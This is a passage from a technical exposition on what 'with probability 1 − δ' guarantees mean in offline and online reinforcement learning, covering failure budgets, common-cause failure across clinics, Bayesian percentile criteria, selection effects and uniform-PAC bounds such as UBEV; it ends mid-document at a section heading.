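Suppose a hospital accepts a 1 percent chance of at least one severe reaction over 1,000 treatments. It can allow half of this risk for the dataset, δ = 0.005, and half for the episodes, with a failure probability of p̄ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per episode. The risk from the episodes is then 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1,000 ≈ 0.00499, and the total is just under 1 percent. If the hospital extends the same policy to 10,000 treatments, the risk from the dataset stays at 0.5 percent, but the risk from the episodes rises to 4.9 percent,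 for a total of 5.4 percent.

A marginal guarantee is an awkward tool for such a budget. Given only a one-episode risk of exactly q, the chance of at least one failure in N episodes can lie anywhere between

q and 1 − (1 − q)^N

The chance of at least one failure in N episodes equals q when the policy fails either always or never, as in environment 2, and 1 − (1 − q)^N when every dataset leads to the same failure rate. Other cases fall in between, because 1 − (1 − p)^N is a concave function of the failure rate p, so its average is lower when p varies across datasets around the same mean. To keep this chance within 1 percent over 1,000 episodes with a marginal guarantee alone, the hospital would need q to be about 0.00001. The split budget allows a one-episode risk of up to 0.005, roughly 500 times as much, because it limits the part of the risk that recurs.

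But a budget for "any failure" counts one severe reaction the same as a thousand. The expected number of failures under the two-level guarantee can be as high as N·(δ + (1 − δ)·p̄). In the hospital's budget, the episodes contribute at most about 0.005 expected reactions, while the dataset can contribute 5, because the guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate on the unlucky 0.5 percent of logs. If each additional reaction does additional harm, the hospital should make δ much smaller than this even split suggests, which usually requires little extra data.

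### Common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several items fail because of a single shared cause and a coupling factor, the mechanism through which the cause affects all of them (Rausand, *Risk Assessment*). For a learned policy, the shared cause is the unlucky dataset, and the coupling factor is that every episode runs the policy learned from it.

The probability that two items both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the items are independent, the second factor is the ordinary failure probability, so two runs with a 4.7 percent risk would both fail with probability 0.2 percent. In environment 2, the second run is certain to fail if the first does, so both fail with probability 4.7 percent. A backup system that runs the same policy therefore adds no protection against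 an unlucky dataset. When a component in a nuclear plant is found to be deficient, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also adjusts the probability that the same deficiency affects all the redundant components in that system. In its experience, this increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's risk significance.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that runs at several places. Compare 20 clinics that all use a policy learned from one dataset with 20 clinics that each use their own independent dataset of the same size. In both cases δ = 0.05, and a clinic is "misled" if the guarantee is false for its policy. If the actual risk is as large as δ allows, the probabilities are:

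| | One shared dataset | 20 separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misled clinics | 1 | 1 |
| At least one clinic misled | 5% | 64% |
| Five or more misled | 5% | 0.3% |
| All 20 misled | 5% | about 10⁻²⁶ |

The shared dataset is safer if even one misled clinic would be a disaster, but separate datasets are safer if patients can move to a neighbouring clinic, because there is then a 99.7 percent probability that at most four of the 20 clinics are misled. A pilot at one clinic is also more informative with a shared dataset, because it tests the policy that the other 19 would use. With separate datasets, a successful pilot gives no information about the other policies.

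The clinics could also pool their records. In environment 2, 20 logs of 29 episodes make a pooled log of 580. The chance that it never contains "right" is 0.9⁵⁸⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, which is also the chance that all 20 separate logs lack it. If the clinics learn separately, the chance that at least one goes left is 62 percent. Pooling is therefore far better than either arrangement in the table, provided that the clinics treat similar patients and their logs don't share a flaw. If a national guideline forbids "right" everywhere, for example, none of the logs contain it, and pooling them doesn't help.

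Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, deals with the same type of risk in hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) compare this to agriculture, where an unexpected shock can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. They prove that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each decision-maker alone.

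*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured how often the same individuals receive a bad outcome from every decision-maker. On standard fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably made this more common, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task. These experiments used ordinary prediction tasks, so they don't measure the size of the effect for policies learned from logs, but the pattern matches the clinic with 1,000 kinds of patient. If 20 clinics use that clinic's policy, a patient of a kind missing from its log gets the failing treatment at all of them. If each clinic used a separate log, different kinds would be missing from each.

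Separate training does not guarantee independent errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate but different models often exist in principle, but standard training methods often fail to produce them without deliberate effort. The 64 percent in the table assumes independent draws. If the datasets overlap or come from doctors with the same habits, the chance that at least one clinic is misled can be lower, and the chance that many are misled at once is higher.

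Relearning a policy from new data adds another chance that its guarantee fails. A clinic that discards its log every month and learns from a new, independent one uses 12 datasets a year. At δ = 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one of the 12 policies violates its guarantee can reach 46 percent. Each violation affects one month of episodes instead of the whole year, so the expected number of affected episodes is the same as with one policy used all year.

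## How the two probabilities come to be confused

Theorems about offline learning usually define their probabilities correctly. The sentences that explain the theorems are looser, and they invite three mistakes:

- taking δ for the failure rate of deployed episodes, so that δ = 0.05 would mean one bad episode in twenty
- taking a bound on average return for a bound on the return of each episode
- taking 1 − δ for the probability that the policy just learned from the log at hand is a good one

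Better wording would prevent most confusion about episodes. The mistake about the log at hand is harder to prevent, because it concerns what a confidence level means once the data have been collected.

### Names, omissions and changing letters

*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) calls δ the "mistake probability". Its formal definition requires the learning algorithm to stop and return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The mistake is therefore returning a policy that isn't ε-optimal, which can happen only once per dataset. A reader might instead take the term to refer to mistakes the deployed policy makes.

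The word "failure" causes the same confusion. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) uses "the failure probability of the algorithm" for the chance that either of two lemmas fails in a learning run, allowing δ/2 for each. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) defines a "failure event" as an event in which its algorithm's performance cannot be guaranteed. Both usages are formally correct, but neither describes the outcome of a single deployed episode.

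*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to describing an episode when it explains δ as a bound on the probability that the policy "fails to achieve a return of at least y when deployed". The formula just above that explanation is correct. Its probability is over possible models of the environment, and its "return" is an expected total reward, which is what we call a value here. In the gambling game, if we know the coin's bias exactly, staking all 25 dollars has a value of 0.45 for certain. The formula then holds for y = 0.45 with δ = 0, even though 55 percent of games return nothing.

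Other statements don't say what the probability is over. Steier's definition of a PAC algorithm, for example, does not name the random quantity, which matters because his survey covers both online and offline learning. For an online learner, the probability includes the episodes it runs during training but not those it runs after deployment. For an offline learner, it is over the draw of the log. A lemma in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) has the same omission. Both statements are correct, and specialists can infer what is missing, but a subscript would make it clear to other readers. Jin and colleagues write P_D, and Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, also put the true model after a vertical bar to mark it as fixed.

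The letters also change meaning from paper to paper. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, uses ε for the confidence parameter in one formula, while *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) uses α.

| Work | Symbol | What it limits | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumer and colleagues | ε | the error rate on new cases | the next case |
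| Steier | ε | the gap in average return | nothing, since ε is not a probability |
| *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* | ε | the probability that the value is below a stated bound | the model of the environment, given the log |
| Lobo and colleagues | α | the probability that the value is below a stated bound | the model of the environment, given the log |
| Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues | δ | the probability of returning a policy that isn't ε-optimal | the samples |
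| Jin and colleagues | ξ | the probability that some estimate is outside its margin | the dataset |

### Bounds on averages

Steier's abstract opens with "When data is scarce or mistakes are costly, average-case metrics fall short" and presents the PAC guarantee as what a practitioner needs instead. But the guarantee itself bounds a difference between two averages.

The introduction shows that the average he objects to is regret, the total loss a learner accumulates while it is still trying things out. The objection is fair, because a learner with acceptable regret might still give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes. His definitions are also correct, but his informal explanation of them is misleading. For example, he writes that a vehicle controller must perform reliably "from the outset, not merely on average over its lifetime". A controller with a PAC guarantee could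 still crash in 1 percent of its trips, if the best policy crashes that often or if ε is large enough to allow it.

Policies can rank very differently by mean score than by the lower tail of their scores. *StepCOPS* (2026) compares 24 candidate policies for language models. The candidate with the highest mean, 82.4, ranks 18th by lower tail, at 49.6. Another ranks sixth by mean, at 78.6, but second by lower tail, at 65.1. Estimating the means with higher confidence would not have revealed these differences in the lower tail.

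*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* corrects the confusion with two experiments. In one, we run a fixed policy many times in a single known environment. The survey calls the variation in returns between runs internal uncertainty. In the other, we draw several environments from a distribution, run the same policy many times in each, and compare the average returns. Their spread is parametric uncertainty. The failure rate p(π) reflects internal uncertainty, while a confidence parameter limits the risk from not knowing the environment. Lobo and colleagues make the same distinction and decline to compare their method with those that guard against internal uncertainty, because the objectives are completely different.

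### Confidence before and after the data arrive

The usual PAC bound is a frequentist statement, in which the environment is fixed and the log is random. Once the log exists, the learned policy's gap either is at most ε or isn't. The confidence level still describes the procedure, which, over many independent logs, would give a true bound at least 1 − δ of the time.

In environment 2, the confidence of 95.3 percent is the probability that "right" appears at least once among 29 logged episodes, and the user can check the log to see whether it does. Suppose the user knows that one action always succeeds and the other always fails. If the log contains "right", the learned policy is certainly optimal. If it doesn't, the policy repeats an action that failed in all 29 episodes and will always fail. The user should therefore believe that the policy is optimal with probability 100 percent or 0 percent,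 depending on the log. The figure of 95.3 percent is the average of these two beliefs over all possible logs, and it is wrong once the user has seen the log. It is correct only before the episodes are logged, when someone has to decide whether 29 will be enough.

The same averaging holds in general. Take any prior, meaning a probability distribution over environments that expresses what the user believes before seeing data, and call a policy good if its gap is at most ε. Then

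E_D[ P(π̂ is good | D) ] = E_M[ P_D(π̂ is good | M) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where M is the environment. Both expressions equal the overall probability that the learned policy is good. On the left we average over logs, and on the right over environments. The inequality holds because the PAC bound applies in every environment that meets its assumptions. So the beliefs that a user should hold after seeing the log average at least 1 − δ, although the belief after a particular log can be far lower.

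By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction δ/t of logs should lead the user to give the policy a probability above t of being bad. With δ = 0.05, up to 10 percent of logs could lead the user to think the policy is more likely bad than good. With δ = 0.0005, at most 0.1 percent could. A very small δ therefore gives some protection against this mistake.

The gap between the two kinds of probability grows when people act only on favourable results. Petrik and Russell point out that an organisation may respond to a low bound on a policy's value by gathering more data or keeping its existing policy. This is sensible, but it means that the deployed policies are mostly those with high bounds. Suppose a company examines 1,000 separate tasks and deploys a new policy only if its lower bound, at δ = 0.05, exceeds the known value of the current one. The method finds an improvement in all 10 tasks where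 one is possible. In the other 990, the new policy is exactly as good as the old one, and the bound is too high 5 percent of the time. The company then deploys 10 real improvements and about 50 false ones, so about 83 percent of the deployed policies bring no improvement, even though each bound had its stated confidence.

Petrik and Russell also state the distinction directly. In a Bayesian analysis, the true transition probabilities are random and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset, whereas in a frequentist analysis, the dataset is random and the guarantee is conditional on the true model. Behzadian and colleagues repeat this distinction and give correct formulas for both, but they write in one sentence that the frequentist assumes the true model "is known". They mean that it is fixed, as they write a few lines later.

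### The Bayesian percentile criterion

To state the probability that this policy, from this log, is good, we need a prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the log to give a posterior, the distribution over environments after seeing the data. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use this approach because a strategy's actual performance often differs from what its designer expected when the model's parameters are only estimates. Their percentile criterion chooses a policy π and a number y so that y is as large as possible while

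P( V(π; M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

V(π; M) is the value of π in environment M. The log D is now fixed, and M is random. The result is a policy and a lower bound on its value, and 1 − δ is the degree of belief that this policy's value is at least that bound. Behzadian and colleagues note that δ = 0.5 would maximise the median value, and that 0.05 is a more typical choice.

Suppose the log from environment 2 has 29 failures for "left" and no record of "right", and the prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each action. With 95 percent posterior probability, the success rate of "left" is at least 0.0017 and that of "right" at least 0.05. Between these two policies, the criterion picks "right", whereas the pessimistic learner picked "left". But the log contains no evidence about "right", so its bound depends entirely on the prior. If the user believes that untried treatments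 rarely work, and has a prior for "right" that averages 1 percent (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the bound for "right" falls to 0.0005 and the criterion picks "left".

The criterion still bounds an average. Behzadian et al. and Lobo et al. both use an example with one action and three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the outcomes' probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. With 80 percent posterior probability, the action's value is at least 0.153. (Lobo et al. report 0.17, but the exact calculation gives the lower figure.) Each episode returns either 0.25 or −1, so no episode returns 0.153.

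The same posterior also provides the missing information about episodes. The probability that the next episode returns −1 is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. With 80 percent posterior probability, the long-run rate of that outcome is at most 7.7 percent. The first statement about failure is marginal and the second has two levels, but both are conditional on the log at hand. They must be calculated separately from the percentile criterion, which uses the posterior only to bound the value.

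The term "value at risk" can also mislead. Maximising the percentile criterion amounts to maximising what Lobo and colleagues call the value at risk of the expected return, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* warns in a footnote that this term, which comes from finance, usually refers to internal uncertainty. A bank's 5 percent value at risk concerns the worst 5 percent of outcomes, whereas the 5 percent in the percentile criterion is a share of possible environments.

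### What the Bayesian answer costs

The most obvious drawback of Bayesian guarantees is that they need a prior. Behzadian and colleagues write that frequentist guarantees don't, but may need "an excessive amount of data" to be useful. They tested both kinds at δ = 0.05 and measured how far the guaranteed value fell below the best value under the average model. On a benchmark with six states, the shortfall was 25 percent for their best Bayesian method and 43 percent for their best frequentist one. On a pole-balancing task, it was 12 percent and 69 percent. The Bayesian bounds are tighter partly because their guarantee is weaker. They hold with the stated probability if environments are distributed as the prior assumes, while the frequentist bounds do so in every environment that the theorem covers.

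Optimising the percentile criterion is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that exact methods for related problems had worked only for small decision processes.

Delage and Mannor found an approximation for Dirichlet priors. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, its error is at most on the order of

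1 / √(δ · N*)

where N* is the number of records of the least-observed action in any state. If the log of environment 2 lacks "right", N* is zero and this limit is infinite. δ also stands outside any logarithm here, so a δ a hundred times smaller requires a hundred times as many records for the same error limit. The logarithmic price of confidence in the PAC theorems does not carry over to this approximation.

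Many researchers therefore use robust decision processes. They construct an ambiguity set, a set of models that contains the true one with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and choose the policy that does best under the worst model in the set. This is efficient for suitable sets but often too cautious. In the example with three outcomes, the exact figure is 0.153, but standard sets guarantee only −0.06 in Behzadian and colleagues' version and 0.025 in Lobo and colleagues'. Behzadian and colleagues reshape the sets to be narrow in the directions that affect value. Lobo and colleagues take a percentile of the estimated value at each state as they solve the problem, instead of building sets.

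### Bounds that depend on the observed data

Without a prior, a user can still learn something from a bound whose width depends on the log. Petrik and Russell describe a standard one for transition probabilities. With confidence 1 − δ, for every state s and action a at once, the true probabilities of the next state differ from the logged frequencies by at most

√( (2 / n(s, a)) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) )

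Here n(s, a) is the number of records of that action in that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the differences are summed over all next states. For 10 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.17 after 1,000 records and 1.66 after 10. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound gives no information with six records or fewer.

Such a bound reveals thin coverage. In environment 2, when the log lacks "right", the learner's lower bound on the success rate of its own policy is 0. This bound is correct, and it gives the user a reason not to deploy the policy. The user gets no such warning from the claim of a zero gap "with 95.3 percent confidence".

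But the counts don't show whether the outcomes were unlucky. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients, and by chance it worked for 65 of the 100 in the log. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 subtracts a margin of 0.12 and gives a lower bound of 0.53, which is above the true rate of 0.5. A log of 100 patients with typical outcomes would have the same margin, so the user has no reason to be suspicious. The width of the bound depends on the data, but 1 − δ still describes the procedure, as it does for a bound of fixed width.

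### Choosing the best of several policies

A stated confidence level can also fail to hold when someone computes many bounds and reports only one. Suppose a team learns 20 policies from one log, computes a lower bound for each at δ = 0.05, and reports the policy with the highest bound. Each bound is false with probability at most 5 percent, but the probability that the reported bound is false can exceed 5 percent, because choosing the highest bound favors those that are too high.

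*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) illustrates this with 100 identical policies, each tested on fresh simulations. Their bounds differ only by chance, so the best bound comes from the luckiest test. With 20 identical policies, the best bound is false whenever at least one of the 20 is. If each bound is false independently with probability 5 percent, the best one is false with probability 64 percent, as for the 20 clinics with separate datasets. When all the bounds come from one log, their errors are not independent, and this probability can be anywhere from 5 percent, if all 20 bounds fail together, to 100 percent, if no two ever fail together.

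*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) calls this the winner's curse and notes that standard methods don't account for it if they treat the selected policy as fixed in advance.

The simplest remedy is the union bound. If each policy's bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/20 = 0.0025, all 20 bounds hold together with probability at least 95 percent, so the winner's bound also holds with at least that probability, however the team chose it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe the same division for picking the best policy from a finite class. With Hoeffding's inequality, the logarithm doubles from ln 20 to ln 400, so the margins widen by a factor of about 1.4.

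Alternatively, the team can choose a policy using half of the log and certify it on the other half at the full δ = 0.05. In this example, halving the data widens the margin by the same factor of 1.4. The team also has less data for choosing the policy, but the margin does not grow with the number of candidates, which favours splitting when there are hundreds of policies to choose from.

Less conservative corrections exist. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) in effect corrects only for candidates that are close competitors of the winner. *StepCOPS* tests its 24 candidates in steps instead of giving each a fixed δ/24. It certifies an average of 10.8 candidates per trial, compared with 7.4 under the fixed division, and its guaranteed floor is 1.5 points higher.

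Some theorems already include the correction. The bound in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* holds for all candidate policies at once, but its margin depends on weights assigned to the policies before the data are seen. With 20 equally weighted policies, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(20/δ), which has the same effect as dividing δ by 20. The good event of Jin and colleagues covers every state, action and step, so their learner can also search all policies without further correction.

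A posterior probability needs no adjustment for selection, because it is already conditional on the whole log, but the benefit depends on the prior. If the prior makes the values of the 20 identical policies independent, with every value equally likely, the winner's value is overestimated nearly as much as with the uncorrected bounds. Using a prior in which the policies' values are similar pools the evidence across them and removes most of the overestimate.

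Choosing δ after looking at the results is also a form of selection. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) reports in a footnote that δ was adjusted because, at δ = 0.01, all the intervals for some datasets were too wide to be informative. The paper also notes that comparing three policies lowers the overall confidence. A theorem that assumes δ is chosen in advance does not cover this kind of adjustment.

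### Four questions about any "with probability 1 − δ" claim

1. What is random, and what is fixed? The probability may be over the draw of the log, the unknown environment, a deployed episode, or some combination of these.
2. What exactly has probability 1 − δ? If it is a bound on a policy's value or gap, it concerns an average. A limit on how often episodes go wrong requires a bound on the failure rate for a named bad outcome.
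3. Does the probability apply before or after seeing the log? If before, check what the log itself reveals, such as actions that it hardly contains. If after, ask for the prior and whether a different reasonable prior would change the answer.
4. How many policies, bounds and values of δ did someone try before reporting this one? The stated δ has to cover all of them, unless separate data confirmed the final choice.

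## Uniform-PAC bounds on the number of poor episodes

An online learner collects its own data and can update its estimates and change its policy after each episode. A guarantee can therefore limit how many episodes it spends on poor policies. A policy counts as poor if its average return is low, so this does not limit how many individual episodes have low returns.

### Counting episodes by their gap

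Let πₖ be the policy that the learner uses in episode k. Its gap, the number of episodes with a gap above ε, and the regret after T episodes are

Δₖ = V(π*) − V(πₖ)

N_ε = number of episodes k = 1, 2, 3, … with Δₖ > ε

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill compare guarantees of three main kinds. F stands for a different function in each, which also depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps:

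- **PAC**, for one ε fixed in advance: P( N_ε > F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ
- **High-probability regret**, for all T at once: P( R(T) > F(T, ln(1/δ)) for some T ) ≤ δ
- **Uniform-PAC**: P( N_ε > F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for some ε > 0 ) ≤ δ

A PAC bound here limits the number of poor episodes, whereas in offline learning it limits the suboptimality gap of the single policy that the learner returns.

A PAC learner with ε = 0.1 may use a policy with a gap of 0.05 forever, because only gaps above ε count. Many PAC algorithms do this because they are designed to stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. A learner with low regret can still keep returning to a bad policy. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives the example of a learner whose gap is 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero in all others. After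 a million episodes its regret is only 1,000, or 0.001 per episode.

Uniform-PAC excludes both patterns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is finite for every ε, however small, so the gaps converge to zero. The regret is also small. A gap Δₖ exceeds every ε between 0 and Δₖ, so we can compute the total of the first T gaps by adding up, over all ε, how many of them exceed ε:

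R(T) ≤ ∫₀ᴴ min(T, F(ε)) dε

If F(ε) = C/ε² and T is at least C/H², the integral is 2√(CT) − C/H. For C = 100, H = 1 and T = 1,000,000 episodes, the regret is at most 19,900, or about 0.02 per episode. Dann and colleagues show that a PAC bound for a single ε gives a weaker regret bound, of order T^(2/3) at best, and only when the number of episodes is matched to ε.

### How UBEV works

The first algorithm with a uniform-PAC guarantee was UBEV, short for "upper bounding the expected next state value". Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, like pessimistic value iteration, but it adds a margin to each estimate instead of subtracting one. For an action that it has taken n times in a given state at a given step, the margin is

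φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and the term ln ln n counts as zero for n below 3. At step t, the score of an action is the sum of two parts. One is the average observed reward plus φ, capped at 1. The other is the estimated value of the next state plus (H − t)·φ, capped at the highest value that any next state could have. UBEV picks the action with the highest score in each state, runs one episode, updates its counts and plans again.

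On the good event, the optimistic value is at least V(π*), so the gap of πₖ is at most the difference between its optimistic and true values. That difference is large only if πₖ often reaches states and actions with wide margins. Running πₖ then adds records there and narrows the margins, so large gaps can occur only a limited number of times. In the offline theorem of Jin and colleagues, the gap is bounded by the margins along the path of the best policy, where the learner can't collect more records.

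The margins have to hold at all times. If UBEV stopped using new data, the remaining uncertainty could leave it with a small gap forever. It therefore updates its estimates infinitely often, and each update is another chance for an estimate to fall outside its margin. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest errors of a running average shrink like √(ln ln n / n) as the number of observations n grows, slightly more slowly than 1/√n. A margin of any fixed multiple of 1/√n will therefore eventually fail, even if it holds with 95 percent probability at any given n.

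One remedy is a union bound over all sample sizes, with a failure probability proportional to δ/n² at sample size n. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the total failure probability is at most a constant multiple of δ, and the margins shrink like √(ln n / n). UBEV uses the tighter rate √(ln ln n / n), which is the best possible. With 50 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the term 2 ln ln n widens the margin by only 17 percent after a million records and 21 percent after a trillion.

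Some earlier algorithms use margins of √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far. These margins also hold at all times, but an action's margin grows while the learner isn't using it. Suppose an action is 0.5 worse than the best one. The learner returns to it whenever its margin exceeds about 0.5, so it takes the action about 55 times in the first million episodes and 111 times in the first trillion. It never stops returning, so N_ε is infinite for every ε below 0.5.

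With probability at least 1 − δ, UBEV satisfies for every ε at once, apart from constants and logarithms,

N_ε ≤ (SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S)

For small ε this is close to SAH⁴/ε². Dann and colleagues also give a lower bound of order SAH³/ε² for any algorithm, so UBEV's count is within a factor of about H of the best possible. UBEV's regret grows as H²·√(SAT) when T is large.

These worst-case bounds can be very loose. The smallest test problem in the paper has 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives 75 million episodes, before constants and logarithms, but the experiment lasted only 10 million, so the bound would allow a gap above 0.1 in every episode. UBEV still learned considerably faster than a similar algorithm with √(ln T / n) margins. Three older PAC algorithms would never have changed their policy in 10 million episodes, so the experimenters shortened the waiting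 periods between updates by a factor of a thousand for two of them and a million for the third.

### One δ for a whole learning run

The confidence parameter δ now covers an entire learning run. The randomness comes from the starting states, next states and rewards, and from any random choices by the learner. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) states the definitions so that they include randomised algorithms. UBEV's good event requires all estimates to stay within their margins in every episode, so the risk δ applies once per run, just as it applies once per log in offline learning.

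A uniform-PAC bound at level δ can fail with probability up to δ, and it does not limit the number of poor episodes on the runs where it fails. A learner that with probability δ uses the worst policy forever, and otherwise always uses the best policy, would satisfy any such bound.

No algorithm can remove this risk entirely. Dann and colleagues prove that a learner can't have a finite PAC count for small ε and also keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T in every environment. Their proof compares two tasks with two actions each. In the first, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.55 and action 2 with probability 0.50. Suppose that, with 95 percent probability, the learner tries action 2 at most 20 times in the whole run. In the second task, action 2 succeeds with probability 0.60 and is the better choice. But the first 20 results could look the same in both tasks, and the learner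 again gives up on action 2 within 20 attempts with probability at least

0.8²⁰ · 0.95 ≈ 0.011

The learner then loses 0.05 in every later episode. This resembles the result of Zurek and colleagues for offline learning, although here the learner could have collected more data on action 2.

### Poor policies and failed episodes

In environment 1, a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.99 and a steady action always pays 0.90. The episodes that count as poor are exactly those that use the steady action, which can't fail. The steady action has a gap of 0.09. On the good event, UBEV always scores the gamble at least 0.99, so it stops choosing the steady action once that action's margin is below 0.09. With δ = 0.05, this happens after about 1,300 uses.

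| First million episodes | Steady action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the policy | 0.09 | 0 |
| Included in N_ε for ε below 0.09 | yes | no |
| Number of episodes | at most about 1,300 | at least about 998,700 |
| Expected number of failed episodes | 0 | about 10,000 |

As the run continues, the number of poor episodes stays finite, while the number of failed episodes grows without limit.

Δₖ is the gap of the treatment policy in episode k, not the harm to patient k. Dann and colleagues blur this distinction when they explain why regret is a bad measure in medicine, where they want to tell "infrequent severe complications (few large Δₖ)" from "frequent minor side effects (many small Δₖ)". Suppose the best drug has no side effects. Drug B causes a severe complication that lowers the return by 1 in one patient out of 1,000, and drug C causes a mild headache that lowers the return by 0.001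 in every patient. Both drugs have a gap of 0.001 in every episode, so they produce equally many small Δₖ and the same N_ε at every ε. If the best drug itself causes the severe complication, its gap is zero and N_ε doesn't count the complications at all.

Their description fits one case, in which a treatment harms nearly everyone who receives it and the learner gives it to only a few patients. They are also right that a learner with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, while a uniform-PAC learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, could not. This valuable guarantee covers the choice of treatment but not complications.

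A second count can distinguish the two drugs. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) counts both episodes with a large gap and episodes in which the policy violates a constraint by more than ε. Constraints in such models usually limit an expected total cost. If the cost is 1 for a severe complication and 0 otherwise, that expected cost is the per-episode failure probability p(πₖ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then uses policies whose complication rate exceeds the permitted level by more than ε in only finitely many episodes. Complications can still continue at up to about the permitted rate.

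The count also depends on how the gap treats the starting state. Dann and colleagues average the gap over all starting states, while He and colleagues measure it from the state where episode k begins. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 equally common kinds of patient, and its policy matches the best policy except that it always fails for one kind that the best policy would cure. The first definition gives every episode a gap of 0.001. The second gives a gap of 1 when a patient of that kind arrives and 0 otherwise, so the episodes counted are those of the patients at risk. This second gap still averages over everything that happens after the patient arrives.

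### Poor policies late in a run

A uniform-PAC bound limits how many poor episodes there are, but not when they occur. If it allows 1,000 episodes with a gap above 0.5, the last of them could come after a million good ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this could be catastrophic in safety-critical applications. They propose a stronger condition:

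P( Δₖ ≤ F(δ, k) for all k ) ≥ 1 − δ

where F shrinks as k grows. They show that the fastest possible rate is about 1/√k, and that a learner with such a guarantee is also uniform-PAC.

Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data show it to be inferior achieve this rate, but optimistic algorithms don't, even when their uniform-PAC count is nearly optimal. Liu and colleagues construct two-action tasks on which one optimistic algorithm still has a gap of order k^(−1/4) at some late episode k. If k is 10,000, that gap is 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 at the optimal rate.

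They also give an algorithm for tasks with many steps, but it lists every policy that assigns one action to each state and step. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) such policies, so the algorithm isn't practical. The stronger condition also doesn't prevent the failures in environment 1, because the gamble has a gap of zero in every episode. It prevents late catastrophes only when they come from a policy with a poor average.

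### What carries over to a fixed dataset

A policy learned from a fixed log and deployed unchanged has the same gap in every episode. N_ε is therefore either zero or the total number of episodes, and a finite bound on it over an endless deployment would mean that no episode's gap exceeds ε. The online argument fails because a poor policy no longer generates the data that would correct it.

Environment 2, where "left" always fails and "right" always succeeds, shows how much this feedback matters. A pessimistic learner with a log of 29 episodes has a 4.7 percent chance of going left forever. In every run, UBEV with δ = 0.05 would go left at most nine times, because the margin of "left" then drops below 1 while the score of "right" stays at 1. But offline learning avoids this kind of trial and error. Steier describes the same difference in terms of coverage, which an online learner creates by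 exploring and an offline learner gets from the behaviour policy.

One can also run an online learner for K episodes and then freeze a policy. Taking the last one is risky, since a uniform-PAC bound doesn't exclude a poor policy in any particular episode. If we pick one of the K policies at random instead, the probability that its gap exceeds ε is at most

δ + F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) / K

With δ = 0.05, at most 1,000 poor episodes and K = 100,000, that is 6 percent.

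The margins that hold at all times serve the same purpose offline. Suppose a clinic keeps adding to one log and learns a new policy from it each month. With ordinary margins, the clinic must divide δ among the months, and stopping as soon as a result looks good can invalidate the stated confidence. If the margins hold for every sample size at once, a single good event can cover all the monthly policies, and the clinic can decide when to stop after seeing the results.

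### Larger state spaces

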